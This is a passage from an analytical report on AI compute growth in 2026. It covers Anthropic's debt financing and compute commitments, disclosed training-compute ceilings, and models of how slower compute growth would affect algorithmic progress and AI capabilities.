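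| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Lenders to part B charge 2.75 percentage points more than lenders to A2, partly for Anthropic's own risk and partly because the B lenders are repaid last. They lent before seeing results, but 87% of the money came with a promise from an older company.

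Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for deals of this size, but the guarantees may be harder to repeat on a much larger scale. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. On the first deal's terms, that would require about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would guarantee up to $580 billion. Less would be at risk at any one time, because developers would be paying off early deals as later ones began. But Broadcom and Google also earn much of their money from AI, so an AI slump bad enough to stop Anthropic paying would also weaken its guarantors.

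Anthropic has since made far larger commitments. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to compute and infrastructure, half of it due before December 2030. That half averages about $105 billion a year. Compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio, Anthropic would need about $180 billion of revenue a year to spend $105 billion on compute. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

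How hard that is depends on how fast Anthropic's revenue grows. Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). Revenue would reach a rate of $180 billion in about eight months if it kept growing 47% a quarter, or in 21 months at 15% a quarter. Anthropic can afford some delay, since it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and owes about $70 billion over the following year.

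Anthropic couldn't easily back out of its compute commitments. In September, Reuters found that it would owe about 80% of an earlier total of at least $518 billion even if it didn't use the compute, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The main exception is its contract for xAI's chips, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

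These orders suggest that investors respond to results but don't wait years for each cluster to prove itself. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose 5.7-fold from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $314 billion nine months later, while its annualised revenue rose about 7.6-fold. Anthropic and its backers seem to have raised their commitments as revenue came in from models already on sale, which takes months. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). If revenue stalls, investors will no longer have this evidence and could start to wait as Edelman and Ho describe.

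Anthropic also ordered too little for 2026. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, equal to half its compute bill for the quarter, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. This was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A developer that underestimates demand can therefore still get compute quickly if it pays enough and somebody else has chips to rent out. That will get harder as the largest developers take up more of the world's supply.

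### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more cautious in autumn 2026. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, the day after it reported results, their largest one-day fall since the company listed. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting theirs. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) puts the October loss for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, at more than $2 trillion. AI shares fell further in November and early December.

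Investors had concerns besides AI spending. Alphabet's search advertising had slowed, and nearly $10 billion of legal costs had reduced Meta's profits. But Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, also links the fall in Meta's shares to growing unease about data centre spending.

The four companies barely changed their spending plans for 2026. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft made the only cut among the four, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because other companies delivered data centre capacity late. The cut is therefore evidence of construction delays rather than a reduced willingness to spend. Tesla, a much smaller buyer of AI chips, lowered its plan from over $25 billion to over $20 billion, but Yicai gives no reason.

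So far the hyperscalers have saved money elsewhere, mainly on buybacks. Microsoft has also offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 employees.

But these plans are weak evidence of how companies will respond to lower share prices, because they date from October, before the later falls, and by then the companies had already spent most of their 2026 budgets. The orders they place in 2027 will be better evidence. If they cut those orders, developers that book compute 12 to 18 months ahead would begin to run short of it in 2028.

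Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, which matters most to developers without another profitable business. Anthropic's planned listing could raise up to $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), while OpenAI has postponed its own until 2027. Borrowing instead would be costly for Anthropic if, as Blackstone expects, rating agencies place it just below investment grade.

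### Training and serving customers with the same chips

The chips that train a model can also run it for customers. Anthropic treats all its compute as a single pool, so its researchers can't use the chips that are serving customers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages in 2026. At least three times, Anthropic's attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse.

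Anthropic appears to use most of its compute for R&D, despite the rush of customers. The table uses figures from Anthropic's filing and estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| Compute for paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
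| Compute for training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
| Paying customers' share of compute (at most) | 44% | 27% | |

Anthropic's spending on research compute grew twice as fast as its spending on compute for customers, even though it had more demand than it could serve. It could do this because each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in $6.80 of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.10 a year earlier. Part of the gain came from running models more efficiently.

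The same gain increases the revenue developers give up by keeping compute for research. If unserved customers would pay what existing ones do, moving $1 billion of compute from research to customers would bring in up to $6.8 billion, compared with $1.1 billion a year earlier. The extra customers would probably pay less than the average, which would make the true figure lower, but the incentive to make that move has clearly grown.

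Demand is also likely to keep rising faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce for users grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Developers can respond by raising prices, turning customers away or moving chips from research to serving users.

Moving chips from research to serving customers would slow the growth of training compute before it slowed the growth of total compute. Suppose Anthropic's total compute grows fourfold in a year while the share used to serve paying customers rises from 27% to 50%. The compute left for everything else then grows only 2.7-fold (4 × 50 ÷ 73). If total compute grows fourfold again the following year and the share stays at 50%, the remaining compute also grows fourfold.

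## What developers have disclosed about their training runs

The leading developers' computing capacity has been growing three- to fourfold a year. Their largest training runs may have grown more slowly, but it is hard to tell because developers mostly keep their training compute secret from competitors. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 1, which had 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025, could do that much computation in 72 days at 40% utilisation.

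Grok 4 took 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 28 months earlier, so the largest run grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP after another 17 months, in December 2026. At fivefold a year, it would reach 5 × 10^27. If nobody has trained a larger model than Grok 4 by then, average growth since GPT-4 is only 2.4-fold a year.

In late 2025 some people thought that xAI had already completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, though other estimates put that run closer to 10^26. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, is the first stage of training and comes before reinforcement learning.

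### How outsiders estimate a secret run

Developers often withhold the two numbers needed to estimate training compute with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens (pieces of text). Even a published parameter count can mislead, because many large models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters on each token. Only these active parameters belong in the formula. For example, training a model with 6 trillion parameters, 300 billion of them active, on 50 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 20 times too high.

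Elon Musk has said that xAI is training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters at Colossus 2, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*. To tell whether either run uses more compute than Grok 4's, we would also need the number of active parameters and the amount of training text.

Analysts can also estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. For GPT-4, leaked data examined by SemiAnalysis suggest about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. At roughly 3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 95 days comes to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, or between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25 at 30–50% utilisation. The usual estimate, 2 × 10^25, is near the bottom of that range. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* reports that utilisation varied less than twofold across large runs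 over six years, which makes it a fairly small source of error. Assuming that a run used a whole cluster is a worse mistake, because a site with a million chips might be used to train several models, run thousands of experiments and serve customers at the same time.

When neither method works, analysts can use a third, less reliable one and guess a model's size from its price and speed, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run and usually writes more slowly. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute for paying customers rose about sixfold in a year, so an analyst who assumed no change would have overestimated the cost of running Claude, and perhaps its size, by the same factor. If the analyst also assumed that Anthropic had increased the training text in proportion to the model's size, the estimate of training compute would have been almost 40 times too high.

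All three methods can undercount training compute. Some analysts count only pretraining and leave out reinforcement learning. If a larger model wrote some of the training text, the compute used to generate that text is also missing from the smaller model's total.

### Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on how well Anthropic's models had learned to predict text since 2023. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records.

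His colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same statement that day. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports him adding that outsiders had often overestimated the compute behind Claude and that many of the models had used far less than 10^26. So most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, which came out in 2025.

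Anthropic's statement is probably true, although the company has a political reason to publicise it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define the models they cover, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25. But McCandlish acknowledges in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that the change would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also said that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had listed its shares two weeks earlier, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so a false statement could also have brought lawsuits from investors.

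It is also narrow, because "most" allows exceptions. The most likely exception is Claude Mythos. Draft announcements that leaked in March described Mythos as larger than Anthropic's Opus models, which had been its most powerful, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic has kept internal, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2, the best released Claude model, scored 179.4. Any of the three internal models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

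In December 2024 SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but, without releasing it, used it only to produce training data and feedback for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* gives a plausible reason: a developer gains little from selling a large model if it can transfer most of the abilities to a cheaper one. A list of released models could therefore leave out a developer's largest run.

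### The fivefold trend after the disclosure

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but this trend depends on estimates for individual models that McCandlish says have often been too high. Epoch AI's error range for speculative estimates is so wide that a central estimate of 3 × 10^27 FLOP for a Claude model would be compatible with a true figure of 10^26 FLOP.

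But averaging over many models only cancels out errors that go in different directions. If analysts had overestimated the compute of every 2026 model tenfold and got the 2020 models right, true growth over those six years would be 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 10^(1/6)) instead of fivefold. The real correction is probably smaller, because Anthropic is only one of several developers and some of the others publish enough detail for good estimates. The correction also doesn't affect the record for the largest run, which xAI holds.

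The compute used in Anthropic's training runs seems to have grown modestly. In early 2025 the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Willison (2025). At a typical price of $2 per H100-hour, $30 million would buy 15 million hours, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A Claude model released in September 2026 with just under 10^26 FLOP would mean growth of about 2.6-fold a year. If the $30 million is about right, that rate is an upper limit for most of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's spending on compute grew faster over the same period.

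Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger. Mythos or the internal models may be much bigger, but most of the models Anthropic sold in 2026 apparently aren't.

### How large the runs could have been

At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, less than a third of the number xAI had at Colossus 1 in September 2024. The table shows the largest run that each of several sites could have completed in 100 days at the same utilisation.

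| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 29 |
| New Carlisle | June 2025 | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 10 |
| New Carlisle | March 2026 | 690,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4 |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10^27 | 3 |

In 100 days, Colossus 2 could have performed almost 40 times as much computation as Anthropic's ceiling. A run of that size would also about match fourfold annual growth since Grok 4, so the largest site has kept up with the trend, though training runs may not have.

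Colossus 2 belongs to xAI, though, so New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, is the fairer comparison. Anthropic must have trained some of its 2026 models in 2025, when the site was smaller, but even in June 2025 the site could have supported a training run ten times the ceiling, and by March 2026 it could have supported one 24 times the ceiling. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could therefore have increased the compute of its runs fivefold a year for two years at that one site without further construction.

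The time it takes to build a large site doesn't explain why most Claude runs were this small. It is a better explanation for OpenAI's runs in 2025. By You's estimates, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. That would have tied up roughly half its chips for three months, which You called irresponsible. GPT-5 came out that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. By the end of the year OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, so 200,000 chips would have been about 12% of its stock.

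Lead times could still affect the size of training runs indirectly. If slow construction keeps a developer short of compute overall, a very large run means giving up more experiments or turning away more customers. Anthropic was short of compute throughout 2026. It already had a site big enough for larger runs, and might have chosen them if it had had more chips.

### Experiments and other uses of the same chips

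At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so one such run would take 2.4% of that spending. Anthropic released at least eight models during 2026, and eight separate runs of that size would cost about $1.1 billion, still a minor part of the year's research budget. This fits OpenAI's 2024 accounts, in which final runs took about a tenth of research compute.

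Developers spend so much on experiments because a better method improves every later model. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure their methods are right before they commit to a large run. Grok 4 may be an example of a large run that began before the methods were right. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote CSET's 2022 forecast, thinks xAI tried to make up for weaker methods by spending more.

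Sharing a site between research, customers and tenants also limits the largest run, but it can't account for the whole gap. At New Carlisle, 4% of the March 2026 capacity would have been enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If Anthropic had set aside 10% of the site for one run, that run would have reached 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

### The returns to reinforcement learning

Kaplan's published figures compare models from before and after developers began to rely on reinforcement learning. They include each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining alone. The index scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

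| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared. Among OpenAI's models, the score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while pretraining loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5, with far better pretraining, gained only 10 points. Its training run was very large, but You believes OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A developer that saw these results in early 2025 had good reason to use its next chips for reinforcement learning.

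The timing of wider AI progress also weakly supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers turned to reinforcement learning at roughly the same time, but other things also changed in those years.

Reinforcement learning explains the runs of 2025 better than those of 2026. By late 2025 it was starting to use about as much compute as pretraining. Anthropic's pretraining has also improved a lot since then. Its loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2.

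Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress now matters more than training compute. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. This explains how a small run can produce a leading model, but not why Anthropic didn't use the same methods in a run ten times as large, which should have produced an even better one.

### The cost of serving a larger model

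The price of using the larger model is probably a big part of the answer. If model size and training text grow in proportion, as they usually do, ten times the compute produces a model about 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10), so each token costs roughly 3.2 times as much to produce.

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026. Providing all of them the same service with a model 3.2 times as large would have cost about $7.5 billion. The extra $5.1 billion would recur every six months, while a training run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion once. Anthropic already had more customers than it could serve, so the larger model would have been worthwhile only if people were willing to pay much more for it or if Anthropic saved it for the hardest tasks.

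Anthropic's prices and products fit this account. In 2024 it charged $75 per million tokens written by Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the smallest Claude 3.5 model, Haiku. The leaked drafts described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said Anthropic was working to make it more efficient before a general release. Later in 2026 the company released Claude Opus 5, which costs less to run than Claude Fable 5 and does better at many tasks, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter.

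Developers can avoid the extra cost of serving a larger model by training a small one on much more text. If the model stays the same size, a run with ten times the compute would need ten times the text, and each additional token would improve the model less.

Older servers also limit model size, because a typical one from Nvidia links only eight chips, which have too little memory to run the largest models efficiently. A comment under *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and especially GPT-5 were smaller than the best size for the compute available in 2024, because developers had to run them on these older machines. Newer systems that link many more chips began arriving in large numbers in late 2025. If the comment is right, developers now have less reason to keep their models small, and training runs could start growing quickly again.

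### OpenAI's pretraining and Anthropic's delayed run

OpenAI has disclosed its models' pretraining loss but not the compute used to train them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss on the company's own test text of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and reached 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732.

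Larger runs, better methods or better data could have caused this fall in OpenAI's loss. Anthropic's loss also fell sharply in 2026 while most of its released models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, so OpenAI's lower loss isn't good evidence that its runs have grown. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is a small sample, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

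Other developers may use much more compute than Anthropic for similar results. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he says he has no access to their figures. The ceiling therefore can't be applied to OpenAI, Google or xAI, and one of them could have trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 without anyone outside the company knowing.

Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next flagship model in November 2026 but has delayed the run by at least six weeks, until January or later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with them by then. The delay is unrelated to chips, buildings or power. Smaller experiments are continuing, according to UA.News.

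## How slower compute growth would affect AI progress

Slower compute growth could hold back AI progress by limiting both training runs and the experiments developers use to find better methods. How much progress would slow depends mostly on the effect on experiments. Anthropic, for example, has built leading models with fairly small training runs, but it also spends billions of dollars a year on experiments that improve its methods.

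### Algorithms that need experiments

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that better methods come only from using more compute. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon at 50% success doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

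In the model, time horizon depends on the product of two quantities:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is the compute used for training, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect. A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, A's growth rate settles within months at the level where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. From then on, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.

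If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The factor γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when A × C rises 1%. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant, because time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates until 2025. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fivefold annual growth is 2.2-fold (the square root of 5). If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.8-fold a year, time horizon would grow at 37% of its former rate (log 1.8 ÷ log 5), doubling every 19 months instead of every seven.

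To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods, so differences in their performance come mostly from compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, time horizon rose roughly as their model predicts, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. The gains shrank somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. Two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive.

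They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecast from September 2025, in which compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If gains really do shrink among the largest models, the delays are longer, and models reach 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario illustrative, and OpenAI's spending plans may have changed since.

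The model's second equation leaves out researchers, whether human or AI. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms and progress speeds up without any more chips. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, but they acknowledge that it is contestable. They also tried a version that includes human researchers, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts progress by about 45% instead of 50%. The result could be very different if AI systems made the research workforce grow much faster.

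The model's starting assumption of constant growth rates is also in doubt. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Training compute grew at about its usual rate over this period, so the ratio of progress to compute growth seems to have changed at least once.

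### Gains that multiply independently

In a simpler model, compute and algorithms are separate multipliers. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple what each operation achieves each year, effective compute (A × C) grows 15-fold a year. If compute growth then falls to 1.8-fold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 5.4-fold a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI uses threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold by subtracting the effect of compute from the growth in time horizon, but their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold. The table shows what each estimate implies if compute growth falls from fivefold to 1.8-fold a year. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion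 to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

| Algorithmic gains a year | Effective compute before | After, if algorithms are unaffected | After, if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 5.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 17.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 10.8-fold | 3.5-fold |

Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year while compute grows fivefold, and the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates stays at log 3 ÷ log 5, or 0.68. If compute growth slowed to 1.8-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would improve only 1.5-fold a year (1.8^0.68), for combined growth of 2.7-fold a year.

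If slower compute growth doesn't affect algorithmic progress, overall AI progress continues at 62% of its former speed with threefold algorithmic gains and 70% with sixfold gains. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, overall progress continues at 37% of its former speed, whichever estimate of algorithmic gains is used. A higher estimate therefore implies a smaller slowdown only if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on growing compute. Analysts can't tell from past rates whether it does, because developers' compute for experiments was growing rapidly throughout the years those rates cover.

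A fall in compute growth to 1.8-fold is also a severe case. In the lead-time argument, 1.8-fold is the growth in a developer's spending, and cheaper chips would bring growth in compute to about 2.3-fold.

### Anthropic's faster year

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that since October 2025 the company's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

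Anthropic's training compute may have kept growing and contributed as much to progress as before, but METR found that the extra progress came from other sources. This is consistent with the small training runs used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and it weakens the idea that a developer's progress follows the size of its training runs.

A doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress would also be hard to explain with a model in which only compute matters. Suppose training and experiment compute had both been growing fourfold a year, and λ/β is 0.95, the estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI. To double the pace of progress while training compute still grew fourfold, experiment compute would have to grow about 70-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on research compute, including training, grew 4.9-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Even allowing for cheaper chips,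 that is far short of the growth required. If progress really doubled, either research labour matters a good deal or Anthropic had some other source of improvement that year.

The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on its choices in the analysis. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

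Several outsiders think Anthropic was partly catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. On this reading, each company got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. This would explain why the combined frontier hasn't sped up twice. It would also mean that we can learn little from METR's result about research done by AI.

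dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Claude Mythos fits well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. A larger model could have caused such a jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested in spring 2026 that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use. METR has since seen the company's compute data and rejected faster compute growth as the explanation for the whole period. That is better evidence than a guess from prices, though it doesn't exclude an unusually large run for one model.

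METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that these can't explain why it has lasted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of this evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster.

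The index also favours tasks with answers that a computer can check, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend suggests. A doubling on the index may therefore mean a smaller gain in useful research.

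### OpenAI's sudden fall in loss

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026, given as log-perplexities, show an even sharper change. If these use natural logarithms, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is equivalent to choosing the next piece of text from about 2.5 equally likely options (e^0.91), and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is equivalent to choosing from about 2.1.

Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR with Tom Cunningham. When two straight lines are fitted to the losses over time, the best fit changes slope in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Normally each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should make loss fall more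 slowly over time.

Much of the sevenfold difference comes from how little OpenAI's pretraining improved between 2023 and 2025. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.23, or 0.057 a year. The recent rate is 2.7 times that average. thezvi mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement between 2023 and 2025.

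gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation is a backlog. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI also had compute that its pretraining runs had not yet used. It could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the saved-up improvements and then made several larger runs in quick succession. If so, the steep fall in loss will end when the backlog does.

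OpenAI gives a similar explanation. In a footnote, it attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. It expects AI to contribute more in future, and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

OpenAI's computing stock roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025 while its pretraining loss barely moved, and then loss fell quickly in 2026. Loss therefore doesn't follow compute from year to year. Compute could still matter a great deal, because OpenAI was using much of it for reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure, and for experiments whose results reached its models later.

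If additional compute takes a year or two to improve models, a slowdown in compute growth would also take that long to affect them. Rapid progress in 2027 would then be weak evidence that a slowdown starting that year was harmless.

### Do experiments limit progress?

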